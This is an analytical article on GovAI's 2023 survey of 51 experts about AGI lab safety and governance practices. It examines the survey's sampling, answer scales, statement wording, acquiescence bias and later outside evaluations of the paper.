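# The 2023 expert survey on best practices in AGI safety and governance

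## What the survey asked and why it was made

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre for AI policy, asked 92 specialists what companies should do to reduce the risks of building artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The questionnaire centred on fifty recommendations, nearly all of the form "AGI labs should...", and respondents marked how far they agreed with each. Seven GovAI researchers ran the survey: Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung, David McCaffary, Lennart Heim, Emma Bluemke and Ben Garfinkel. They collected answers from 26 April to 8 May, published the results on 11 May in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and summarised them on 5 June in a blog post, *New Survey*.

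Fifty-one of the 92 experts replied. Across the fifty statements, an average of 85.2% of those who answered each one somewhat or strongly agreed with it. The only statement that failed to get majority agreement was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models.

GovAI ran the survey because there were no settled best practices for companies trying to build AGI. The labs published some information about how they governed themselves and occasionally proposed best practices, but Schuett and colleagues could find no independent effort aimed specifically at these companies. The closest projects covered broader groups of developers. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, had started work on shared safety protocols for large-scale models, and The Future Society, a nonprofit, was preparing an industry code of conduct. GovAI wanted to know which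 practices already had broad support and which needed more work, so that labs could adopt them voluntarily and standards bodies and legislators could draw on them later.

The survey collected expert opinion on what AGI labs should do. It did not ask whether a practice works, so a highly rated practice could still turn out to be useless. It also did not ask what a practice would cost, and it gave respondents no way to explain their ratings.

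### Spring 2023

The survey opened six weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March. OpenAI presented the model as better than ChatGPT at advanced reasoning and at tests such as the bar exam (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, Semafor). Other companies were also putting similar systems into search engines and office software. AGI had been a fringe subject for years, but newspapers and legislators were now discussing it.

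On 4 May, four days before the survey closed, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies to discuss the risks of their products. The White House (2023) readout lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and Alphabet. Schuett and colleagues mistakenly include the chief executive of Google DeepMind among the guests. The next day GovAI held a one-hour online workshop for the people on its invitation list. Twenty-one of them came to discuss how best practices might come about, and the organisers reminded them to fill in the survey.

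Europe was further along and already had a bill, the AI Act, which was the EU's planned general law on AI. Two committees of the European Parliament adopted their negotiating position on it by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The vote took place on 11 May, the day the GovAI paper came out, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023). The committees wanted to require providers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other developers can adapt to many tasks, to assess and mitigate risks and register in an EU database. The full Parliament still had to vote and negotiate with the Council and the Commission, so the law's content was undecided when the experts answered the survey.

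All this may have made respondents more willing to endorse precautions than they would have been a year earlier. The survey had no earlier round to compare with, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Three definitions

Before the statements, respondents read definitions of three terms.

Schuett and colleagues defined AGI as AI systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They made no claim about when, or whether, anyone would build such a system. They conceded that the definition is vague, and it doesn't specify how wide the range must be. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks, so a system could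 plausibly meet the survey's definition but not this stricter one.

The vagueness of "AGI" does limited harm in this survey because, apart from the phrase "AGI labs", only four of the fifty statements mention AGI (one of them is about avoiding hype around it). The term "powerful models" matters more, since it appears in fifteen statements and none of the three definitions covers it. Two respondents who both ticked "strongly agree" may have pictured different systems, one GPT-4 and the other a system several generations beyond it.

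The survey defined "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. It also included companies such as Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research, for instance training very large models. Anthropic fit the definition imperfectly. In a footnote to the blog post, Schuett and colleagues noted that it did not use the word "AGI" in its public communication and preferred to speak of "frontier models" or "transformative AI systems". They included it because people generally took AGI to be its goal.

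Deciding which companies belonged on such a list took judgement that spring. The White House did not invite Meta to its meeting, which a Biden administration official said was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (Fortune, 2023, citing CNN). Readers applying the survey today face the same problem, since later policy documents tend to refer to "frontier" developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so a company can qualify without aiming to build AGI.

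The last definition was of "AGI safety and governance practices", meaning internal policies, processes and organisational structures at AGI labs that serve to reduce risk. This excludes legislation and anything else a government might do on its own initiative. Some of the statements still depend on parties outside the lab. For example, an audit requires an auditor, and a lab can register a large training run with a state body only if that body exists.

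### The practices that come up most often

The statements are short. Three of them run, in full:

- "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models."
- "AGI labs should implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques."
- "AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models."

"Alignment" here means getting a model to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values. Deploying a model means putting it into use, usually by releasing it to customers. Many of the other survey items name a practice in a few words without explaining what it involves. Five practices recur in the discussion of the results and need some explanation.

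A **pre-deployment risk assessment** is the broadest of them. Under the statement, labs should take extensive measures to identify, analyse and evaluate the risks of a powerful model before releasing it. In ordinary risk management these are separate steps: listing the ways the model could cause harm, estimating how likely and how severe each one is, and comparing the result with the level of risk the organisation will accept. The statement does not set that level, so a lab with a high tolerance for risk could assess a model thoroughly and release it anyway.

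A **dangerous capability evaluation** is narrower and more like an experiment. Testers give the model tasks designed to show whether it could do specific harmful things. The statement's examples are misuse potential, the ability to manipulate people, and power-seeking behaviour, meaning attempts by a system to gain resources or influence. In a recent precedent described by Schuett and colleagues, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to examine GPT-4 before its release for situational awareness, persuasion and long-horizon planning, among other behaviours. A separate statement covers whether a lab should pause development after a bad result.

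**Third-party model audits** are carried out by outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. In 2023 such standards were largely missing, and participants in GovAI's workshop listed the lack of appropriate evaluation criteria, including for model audits, as one of the obstacles to best practice. Respondents who agreed with this statement were therefore endorsing outside review in principle, before the criteria for passing had been settled.

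The term "audit" has also taken on a broader meaning since the survey. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues, who include Dreksler and Anderljung from the original survey team, argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of its own models and the way it makes safety decisions. They consider testing models in isolation insufficient and say auditors need deep access to non-public information. The 2023 survey had a separate statement on audits of a lab's governance, which drew somewhat less support than the one on model audits. The figure for model audits therefore doesn't measure support for the company-wide audits proposed in 2026.

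**Red teaming** means attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition from a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which dedicated teams usually carry out with adversarial methods. A capability evaluator typically runs a planned set of tests and reports how the model performed, while a red team looks for any weakness it can find. The two overlap in practice, since a red team may find a dangerous capability. The survey statement specifies *external* red teams, so a lab that uses only its own staff would not meet it. OpenAI had been bringing in outside red teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

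**Safety restrictions** are limits on a model once it is in use. The statement's examples are limits on who can use the model, how they can use it, and whether it can access the internet. The statement is hard to object to because it covers only "appropriate" restrictions.

To see how the five practices fit together, suppose a lab is about to release a model that is very good at writing software. Its risk assessment would include cyberattacks among the possible harms. An evaluation would measure whether the model can find and exploit a security hole without help, and an external red team would try to get it to do so despite its training to refuse. An auditor would check the lab's account of all this. If the model proved good at hacking, the lab might impose a safety restriction, such as limiting the relevant functions to vetted customers. Someone who supports one of these steps has good reason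 to support the rest, so high ratings for all five partly reflect a single opinion.

### The answer scale

The statements followed the definitions, and thirty were compulsory and twenty optional. Respondents then gave their gender and the sector they worked in, and could list practices they thought were missing. The median time to complete the questionnaire was 11 minutes. At that pace, someone who rated all fifty statements spent an average of at most 13 seconds on each, and someone who rated only the compulsory thirty spent at most 22. The ratings were therefore quick judgements, though most respondents already knew the debate.

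Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale, which Schuett and colleagues converted into numbers: "strongly disagree" (-2), "somewhat disagree" (-1), "neither agree nor disagree" (0), "somewhat agree" (1) and "strongly agree" (2). Respondents could also choose "I don't know", which has no number.

There are two ways to boil the answers down. The *agreement share* is the percentage of those who answered a statement who chose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". People who chose "I don't know" stay in the total, so they pull the share down. The *mean score* is the average of the numbers, and it leaves the "I don't know" answers out. Three statements show how the two behave:

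| | Dangerous capability evaluations | Third-party model audits | Notify other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (2) | 44 | 43 | 4 |
| Somewhat agree (1) | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Neither (0) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Somewhat disagree (-1) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly disagree (-2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I don't know | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total answers | 51 | 51 | 38 |
| Agreement share | 98.0% | 98.0% | 42.1% |
| Mean score | 1.88 | 1.80 | 0.44 |

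For capability evaluations, 50 of 51 respondents agreed and one did not know. Of those who agreed, 44 did so strongly (2 points each) and 6 somewhat (1 point each), so the mean score is 94 divided by the 50 people who expressed a view, or 1.88. Model audits have the same agreement share, but the one remaining respondent disagreed. That difference affects only the mean score, and part of the gap between the two means comes from one respondent who agreed strongly on evaluations but only somewhat on audits.

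Schuett and colleagues report that participants on average agreed with all fifty statements, but that one statement lacked majority support. The last column shows how both can be true. Of the 38 people who answered the statement on notifying other labs, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, and 17 were neutral or did not know. Because so few disagreed, the average was still slightly above zero.

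## Choosing and recruiting the experts

No register of experts on AGI safety and governance existed from which to draw names at random, so Schuett and colleagues at GovAI drew up their own list of 92 people to invite (the sampling frame). Of these, 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4%. The survey's percentages therefore describe respondents whom GovAI selected rather than a random sample of experts.

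### Building the list

The researchers first chose four sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (think tanks and other nonprofits), and a mixed group of government, consulting firms and other tech companies. They then selected organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation. This would have missed anyone who worked independently or for an organisation they had overlooked, so they finally added individuals from outside the chosen organisations.

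Schuett and colleagues judged expertise by proxies, such as the number, quality and relevance of a person's publications and their role at a relevant organisation. Publication records are easy to check, but relying on them disadvantages people who do confidential work. Someone who handles security at a lab may have published nothing and could only have qualified through their job. Schuett and colleagues don't explain how they weighed a long list of papers against a senior position, and they don't name the organisations they selected or list all 92 people. Another team following the same four steps would probably produce a different list, and readers can't tell how much it would differ.

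The researchers also considered whether people were available and willing to take part. This was practical, but it may have inflated the response rate, because some people who would have ignored an invitation may never have received one.

Schuett and colleagues call this a purposive sample, meaning that they picked people for what they knew. This was a reasonable choice in 2023. A random sample of all AI researchers would have kept the team's own preferences out of the selection, but most of the people in it would have had little reason to think about whether a company needs a board risk committee. Even among GovAI's hand-picked respondents, 13 of 51 answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, a company-wide approach to handling risk. Few people had thought about such things, and many of them worked at the companies in question or advised governments on them, so the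 team had to approach them individually to find out which practices they would back.

The survey's percentages don't carry over to experts in general. When researchers draw a random sample, they know each person's chance of being in it, and from that they can calculate how far the result is likely to be off. GovAI can't do this, because nobody knows what chance a given expert had of making the list. For example, 50 of the 51 people who answered, out of 92 whom GovAI invited, agreed with third-party model audits, but it would be wrong to cite this as showing that 98% of AGI experts want them.

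GovAI also partly determined the mix of respondents. Lab respondents agreed slightly more on average than the others, so inviting more professors and fewer lab employees might have lowered average agreement.

### Invitations, reminders and anonymity

The survey was open for thirteen days. GovAI emailed the invitations and a reminder through Qualtrics, an online survey service. It wrote to people again in the last three days because it wanted the respondents to be more representative of the list and worried that spam filters had caught the earlier emails.

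The response rate was high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers, as Schuett and colleagues say, but they were writing to people in their own circle, who are more likely to reply than strangers. They concede that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and the names of the respondents support this. Robert Trager gave GovAI itself as his affiliation. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford had co-written a paper with Schuett on auditing language models, which was a source for the survey's statement on governance audits.

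GovAI held a workshop for the invitees on the tenth of the thirteen days the survey was open. The topic was how to create best practices, and discussing that largely presupposes that best practices are a good thing. People who filled in the questionnaire after attending may therefore have answered a little more favourably than they would have the week before. Schuett and colleagues don't report how many responses came in after the workshop.

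The workshop can't explain the most lopsided results, though. Even if all 21 attendees answered the survey after the workshop, the other 30 respondents weren't there. Only one person in the whole survey didn't agree with pre-deployment risk assessment, so at least 29 of those 30 agreed with it. On notifying other labs, 16 of 38 people agreed, so a few attendees swayed by the workshop could have noticeably changed the result.

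To keep the answers anonymous, GovAI collected respondents' consent and views on separate Qualtrics forms, and respondents entered their name and affiliation separately from their views. Schuett and colleagues explained this to them in advance and promised not to publish anyone's demographic data or written comments. The precaution makes sense in such a small group. Only one respondent ticked "consulting firm", for example, so a public spreadsheet with a sector column would have exposed that person's ratings to anyone who could guess their identity. Lab employees also had to be able to call for practices their employer had not adopted.

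Because of this protection, outsiders can't rerun the comparisons between sectors or check whether a few people account for most of the disagreement on a topic within one group.

Thirty-three respondents agreed to let GovAI publish their names. They added their names after completing the survey, did not see the paper before publication and did not speak for their employers. Readers can tell from the list that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, took part, but not whether he thinks labs should notify each other before a release.

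### Who answered

Respondents could choose more than one sector, and the 51 respondents made 57 choices in total. Schuett and colleagues calculated their sector percentages out of 57, which understates the share of respondents in every sector. The percentages in the last column below are out of 51 instead, so they add up to more than 100%.

| Sector | Times ticked | Share of 57 choices | Share of 51 respondents |
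|---|---|---|---|
| AGI lab | 25 | 43.9% | 49.0% |
| Academia | 13 | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Nonprofit organisation | 7 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Think tank | 6 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Other tech company | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Consulting firm | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Other | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Prefer not to say | 3 | 5.3% | 5.9% |

About half of the respondents worked at AGI labs, the kind of company the survey was about. The published figure of 43.9% understates their share. Without the three people who did not disclose their sector, lab respondents were 25 of 48, a slight majority.

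Schuett and colleagues don't break the 92 invitees down by sector, so it isn't clear why so many respondents were lab employees. GovAI may have invited a lot of them, or they may have been keener to answer.

Nobody reported working in government, although government was one of the options and GovAI had meant to cover it. An official could be among the three respondents who preferred not to say. This is a gap in a survey whose findings are offered to regulators. Two of the statements are that labs should register large training runs with a state body and that they should notify the state before deploying a powerful model. As far as anyone can tell, no respondent worked for the kind of body that would have to receive and act on these reports.

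Thirty-two respondents were men and 14 were women, and five preferred not to give their gender.

The named respondents give a rough idea of which labs took part. Eleven of the 33 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one (Jason Clinton) gave Anthropic, and nobody gave OpenAI. OpenAI staff may still have taken part, because 18 respondents were unnamed and most of them probably worked at labs. If everyone on the public list who worked at a lab listed that job, then 12 of the 25 lab respondents are named and 13 are not, whereas only five of the 26 other respondents are unnamed. Depending on where those 13 worked, Google DeepMind supplied between 11 and 24 of the 25 lab respondents, so the "experts from AGI labs" could have come from a fair spread of companies or mostly from one.

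The named respondents from outside the labs came from a small number of places, and the universities and think tanks on the list are all British or North American. Four people listed an affiliation with the University of Oxford and two with research centres at Cambridge, one of them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. The blog post by Schuett and colleagues lists three people under Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, one of them as an adviser.

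### The 41 who did not answer

Forty-one of the people GovAI invited did not respond. Their views are unknown, but it is possible to calculate how much their answers could have changed the results.

Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed with the statement on pre-deployment risk assessment. Support among all 92 invitees must lie between 54%, if none of the 41 who did not respond agreed, and 99%, if all of them did.

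The same sum works for any statement. For an optional one, the missing answers include those of respondents who skipped it, so the range is wider:

| Statement | Answered | Agreed | Lowest possible share of the 92 | Highest possible share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 51 | 50 | 54% | 99% |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 51 | 47 | 51% | 96% |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 51 | 37 | 40% | 85% |
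| Notifying other labs (optional) | 38 | 16 | 17% | 76% |

Sixteen of the fifty statements would have majority support among the 92 invited experts even if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, because at least 47 respondents agreed with each one. The sixteen include model audits, external red teaming and dangerous capability evaluations. None of the twenty optional statements could reach 47, since no more than 39 people answered any of them.

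The worst case is far-fetched. It assumes that none of the 41 people who didn't reply would have supported risk assessments, even though GovAI picked all 92 people by the same criteria and nearly everyone who replied did. People often fail to answer surveys for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a full inbox or the spam filters GovAI was worried about. Most of the 41 would presumably have agreed with a statement this mild.

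It is easier to imagine all 41 non-respondents agreeing with this statement, but that still isn't the most likely outcome. People who thought AGI was a marketing slogan, or who objected to how the questions were phrased, had a good reason to ignore the invitation, so they are probably more common among the 41 than among the 51 who responded. If 80% of the 41 agreed, support across the whole list would be about 90%. The 80% is only an illustration, but a figure near it seems more plausible than 0% or 100%.

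An ordinary confidence interval doesn't capture any of this. For 50 out of 51, the standard 95% interval runs from about 90% to almost 100%, but it only measures random sampling error, and these 51 people weren't a random sample. GovAI picked 92 people, and 51 of them chose to reply. If sceptics tended not to reply, the result is too high, and inviting ten times as many people in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the error. The 95% intervals that Schuett and colleagues draw around the mean scores in their charts have the same limitation, though they acknowledge in the text that self-selection may have made the respondents less representative of the list.

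### Were the respondents too safety-minded?

The range from 54% to 99% applies only to people on GovAI's list. Two years later, an outside evaluator raised a more serious worry about who was on that list.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, mainly in economics and quantitative social science, published two evaluations of the survey on 27 May 2025. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and David Reinstein managed the process, and both evaluators remained anonymous. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy and for discussions of AI safety. The second evaluation, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), came through a separate stream for applied and policy work. The managers declared a minor conflict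 of interest in connection with it, which is a reason to give that evaluator's high marks a little less weight.

The other evaluator objects to the sample. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists "over-representation of safety-minded respondents" among the paper's key limitations. It also mistakenly credits the survey with finding support across "governments", although no respondent reported working in one. In a passage reproduced in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025), the evaluator adds that the risk matters even more because over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The figure in the table above is 49%.

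The lab employees who answered may not have been typical, which could explain why they supported new restrictions on their employers. The named ones include Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who had written about the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team. GovAI sought people with a record in safety and governance, and at a lab those are mostly people who work on safety. Their answers are weak evidence of what sales staff or senior managers at the same companies think.

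The evaluator is probably right, and the problem is hard to avoid. People who think AGI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying how to control it than people who think the whole idea is overblown, who mostly work on something else. Choosing respondents for their expertise therefore also selects people who are concerned about AGI. Similarly, nuclear inspectors would overwhelmingly agree that power plants need inspecting, but they would also know far more about inspections than a random sample of engineers, so it would be silly to ignore them for being in favour.

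Schuett and colleagues defended their sample in the 2023 paper. They argued that 51 respondents is a small number but the field was small too, and that the 92 people they invited included many of its leading experts. This is a good answer to the complaint that the survey was too small. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the respondents thought alike, because even a survey of everyone in a like-minded field would find agreement. The claim about leading experts is also hard to check, because nobody has counted the leading experts in AGI governance and the authors decided who qualified.

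"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance" says that its sample probably missed leading experts. It recommends that a future survey include experts from safety engineering, organisation studies, human-computer interaction, and science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. It also suggests including people from other industries where accidents can be catastrophic, such as aviation and nuclear power, and researchers who are more junior or less well known.

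These people would not necessarily have agreed less. An aviation safety specialist might have found it obvious that labs should report accidents and near misses, but might have refused to endorse "appropriate safety restrictions" without knowing who decides what is appropriate.

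## Writing the fifty statements

Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from four sources. Labs already followed some of the practices, such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it. Others were only planned. OpenAI, for example, had announced that it would commission outside audits of its models. Incident reporting and audits of a lab's governance came from the research literature, and further ideas came from discussions with experts and colleagues.

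The researchers don't give a source for each statement or explain how they decided what to include. If a practice is missing, they may have rejected it, overlooked it or run out of room. They do say the questionnaire's length limited how many practices they could cover.

Only thirty statements were compulsory, presumably also to limit the survey's length. Schuett and colleagues don't explain how they picked the twenty optional ones, which include four of the five statements with the lowest mean scores. The published lists mark optional statements with an asterisk, but leave it off the one about appointing a chief risk officer, so only nineteen are marked. That statement must have been optional, because only 38 people answered it, while all 51 respondents answered every compulsory statement.

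For their discussion of the results, Schuett and colleagues sorted the statements into eight areas. Respondents never saw these headings.

| Area | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 8 | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities; pause if they turn up; increase computing power only gradually |
| Deployment | 8 | Release models in stages; check who the customers are; treat major updates like new models |
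| Post-deployment | 4 | Monitor how people use a system; report accidents and near misses |
| Risk management | 6 | Assess risks before training; appoint a chief risk officer; set up a board risk committee |
| External scrutiny | 7 | Commission model audits; reward people who report flaws; give independent researchers access |
| Information security | 6 | Guard against espionage; have at least two people make critical decisions |
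| Communication | 8 | Publish an alignment strategy; avoid hype; notify the state before a release |
| Other | 1 | Run background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees |

The counts add up to 48 because the discussion leaves out two statements, one on publishing the results of internal risk assessments and one on publishing the results of external scrutiny. Both would fit under communication.

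### How the wording invites agreement

All fifty statements, including the few prohibitions, recommend some form of caution. The survey had no statement like "AGI labs should be free to release models without consulting anyone". Someone who ticked "somewhat agree" fifty times without reading would therefore look the same as a moderate supporter of everything on the list.

Many statements also contain a qualifier that makes them hard to disagree with. Safety restrictions should be "appropriate", measures against espionage should be "adequate", and labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who thinks today's models are harmless can agree with the last statement, because they don't expect labs to detect such capabilities soon. To disagree, they would have to think that a lab should continue developing a model however dangerous it is, or that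 pausing is pointless because a competitor would continue.

Three statements contain an "unless". Under one of them, labs should publish the results of their internal risk assessments "unless this would unduly reveal proprietary information or itself produce significant risk". The lab would presumably decide for itself what "unduly" means, so it could publish nothing and still claim to comply.

Qualifiers can't fully explain the high ratings. The statements on model audits and external red teams have no such exception, and 98% of respondents agreed with each. Agreement was lower, between 84% and 90%, for the three statements with an "unless". Schuett and colleagues may have added exceptions where they expected resistance, in which case agreement would have been even lower without the exceptions. The statement that drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%, is an unconditional ban on deploying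 models "much more capable than any existing models". It might have drawn less disagreement with an exception for models that the lab had shown to be safe.

None of the statements includes a cost or a date. A few include a trigger but leave it undefined. Under one, for example, labs should register training runs "above a certain size" with the state. That size would have been hard to specify in 2023. Participants in GovAI's workshop listed how to define such thresholds, including the amount of computing power, among the questions that still needed research.

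The missing dates matter because respondents probably had different ones in mind. Schuett and colleagues concede that some may have taken "should" to mean "now" or within a year or two, and others "as we approach AGI". This makes a large difference for the statement that labs' information security should "eventually" match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. A respondent who thought AGI was twenty years away could agree without wanting any lab to spend more on security this year.

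Some statements also combine several claims. Of 51 respondents, 49 agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses "to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs". They may all have wanted both, but someone who cared only about telling the state had no way to say so. Similarly, the statement on internal audit combines having an audit team with keeping it independent of senior management and having it report directly to the board. A respondent who liked the team but not the reporting line had to decide which mattered more.

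The statement on API access has the softest wording. It says labs should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an API (application programming interface). Customers then send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers, so the company can monitor them and cut them off. A lab could consider this, decide against it and still comply, so the 76.5% of respondents who agreed didn't necessarily want an API-only policy. Schuett and colleagues regret the phrase and suspect that the usual "should" would have produced less agreement.

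### Jargon and labels

Two statements included technical frameworks as examples, and both drew many "I don't know" answers. The first was that labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 31000. NIST is the US government's standards institute, and ISO is an international standards body. Thirteen of the 51 respondents (25.5%) answered "I don't know" to this statement. The second was that labs should comply with information security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and seven respondents (13.7%) answered "I don't know."

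Schuett and colleagues blame the examples, which they think were too specific. That is probably part of the explanation, but each statement cited one NIST document and one ISO standard, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that most people can guess what an information security standard is for, while "enterprise risk management" means little to anyone who hasn't worked in corporate governance. Schuett and colleagues admit they should have described it more accessibly. The statement also said the framework should focus primarily on the lab's impact on society, whereas companies normally use such frameworks to manage risks to themselves.

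Framework names confused people, but 22.2% also answered "I don't know" to the statement on notifying those whom a model will harm, which mentions no framework.

Each statement also has a short title, and one of these, "No open-sourcing", was misleading. Open-sourcing here means publishing a model so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The full statement was that labs should open-source a powerful model only if they can show that this is safe enough, but the title made this condition sound like a ban. Schuett and colleagues changed it to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the text and charts "to avoid misconceptions", but the old title remains in the full list of statements. Someone who cites the list could easily report that 84% of the experts opposed open-source AI, even though a keen supporter of open-source AI could have agreed with the statement.

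Other titles also need careful reading. The statement titled "Military-grade information security" is about eventually matching the information security of intelligence agencies, and it doesn't contain the word "military". "Notify affected parties" covers only people whom the model will affect negatively. The charts show only the titles, so anyone citing a result should quote the full statement.

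### Acquiescence bias

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than one hundred studies that found it and discuss three explanations. Some people are polite by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others assume that the researchers believe the statement and defer to them. Others stop thinking early, and they tend to end up agreeing because people find it more natural to look for reasons why a claim is true than for reasons why it is false.

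Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving two randomly chosen groups opposite versions of a statement. In an experiment within the European Social Survey, one group rated the claim that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with their patient before deciding on it, and the other group rated the same claim with "rarely". Without acquiescence, about as many people should agree with "usually" as disagree with "rarely". If more agree with "usually", some of them are probably agreeing regardless of what the statement claims. Someone who thinks doctors do this half the time could disagree with both versions, but that would add to the disagreement with "rarely", so it couldn't be mistaken for acquiescence.

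Saris and colleagues also tested a third version, which asked how often doctors do this and offered answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". They call this an item-specific question because the answers describe the thing being asked about rather than the respondent's attitude to a statement. Respondents answered questions on the same topics in more than one format, and the researchers used the correlations between their answers to estimate how much each format reflected people's opinions and how much error it added. Across many such experiments, agree/disagree questions did much worse.

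Earlier comparisons had produced mixed results, but a literature review, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, also favours item-specific questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) reports that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters, has adopted them.

The bias can be large. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly gave people opposite versions of yes-or-no questions about politics in a series of surveys in the United States and China, including six run between September 2016 and April 2021. Acquiescence raised the apparent number of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than 50%. At that rate, a theory that 20% of people believe would seem to have over 30% support.

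Applying that figure to GovAI's experts would be a mistake. Hill and Roberts surveyed the general public on matters that many people had never thought about, and a follow-up paper, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that inattentive and fraudulent participants in an online panel had produced one of the patterns in their data. GovAI invited its respondents by name. Acquiescence is more common among less educated people, according to *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values across Europe, and GovAI's respondents were unusually well educated. Respondents such as Stuart Russell are also unlikely to have endorsed practices like internal audits out of deference to GovAI's status.

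Two of the three explanations still apply, though. Many respondents knew the researchers and may have wanted to be supportive. They were also working quickly through at least thirty statements in the same format, and people tend to take shortcuts under those conditions.

None of the statements was reversed, so the effect of acquiescence can't be measured. But only 29 of the 51 respondents agreed with the compulsory statement on enterprise risk management, so at least 22 weren't simply agreeing with everything. Acquiescence probably raised agreement more on statements with middling results, where a respondent with no firm opinion could tick "somewhat agree", than on model audits, where 43 people strongly agreed.

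The ranking of the statements is also likely to be more reliable than the percentages. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, a study of agree/disagree questions in political science, reports that the format can inflate the share of people who endorse a statement, but finds the evidence less clear on whether it distorts how answers relate to other variables. If the bias raised all fifty results by a similar amount, the consensus would look stronger, but the same practices would still rank highest.

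Even careful respondents can have trouble with this format, because they may disagree with a statement for opposite reasons. One statement is that labs should only gradually increase the computing power they use for their largest training runs. Someone who wanted no limit would disagree, but so might someone who wanted the runs to stop growing. Saris and colleagues point out that "strongly" is ambiguous too, since it can express how extreme an opinion is or how sure the person is of it.

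### Agreement in principle

One of The Unjournal's evaluators objected that the statements capture "agreement in principle" and don't make respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance. The evaluator asked, for example, whether respondents would still have supported audits that significantly delayed a product. One of the key limitations The Unjournal lists for the paper is that it is hard to draw conclusions about implementation from abstract agreement.

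The statement on third-party model audits shows what is at stake. Below is the original, followed by two invented versions with more detail.

| Level of detail | Wording | What agreement would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Principle (the original) | AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. | Whether outside review before a release is a good idea |
| Procedure | Before releasing a model that cost over $100 million to train, AGI labs should let a regulator choose an auditor, give the auditor full access and fix any serious faults the auditor finds. | Whether this particular kind of audit is acceptable |
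| Procedure with a stated delay | The same, with the addition "even if this delays the release by three months". | Whether this kind of audit is worth a three-month delay |

Almost everyone agreed with the original statement, presumably including people with very different audits in mind. The second version would separate them, but a "disagree" would be harder to interpret because respondents could disagree without opposing audits. One might object to the regulator choosing the auditor, and another might think the $100 million threshold is too high because a cheaper model could also be dangerous.

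Researchers could see how much the delay matters by comparing answers to the second and third versions. If 40 of 51 respondents accepted the procedure and only 25 still accepted it with the delay, at least 15 would support the audit only if it didn't hold up the release for three months. Even the third version wouldn't measure the same thing for everyone, because a respondent who wants AI development to slow down might see the delay as a benefit.

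Schuett and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2023. They suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find out which practices had broad support before working out the details, which they thought was too much for a single survey.

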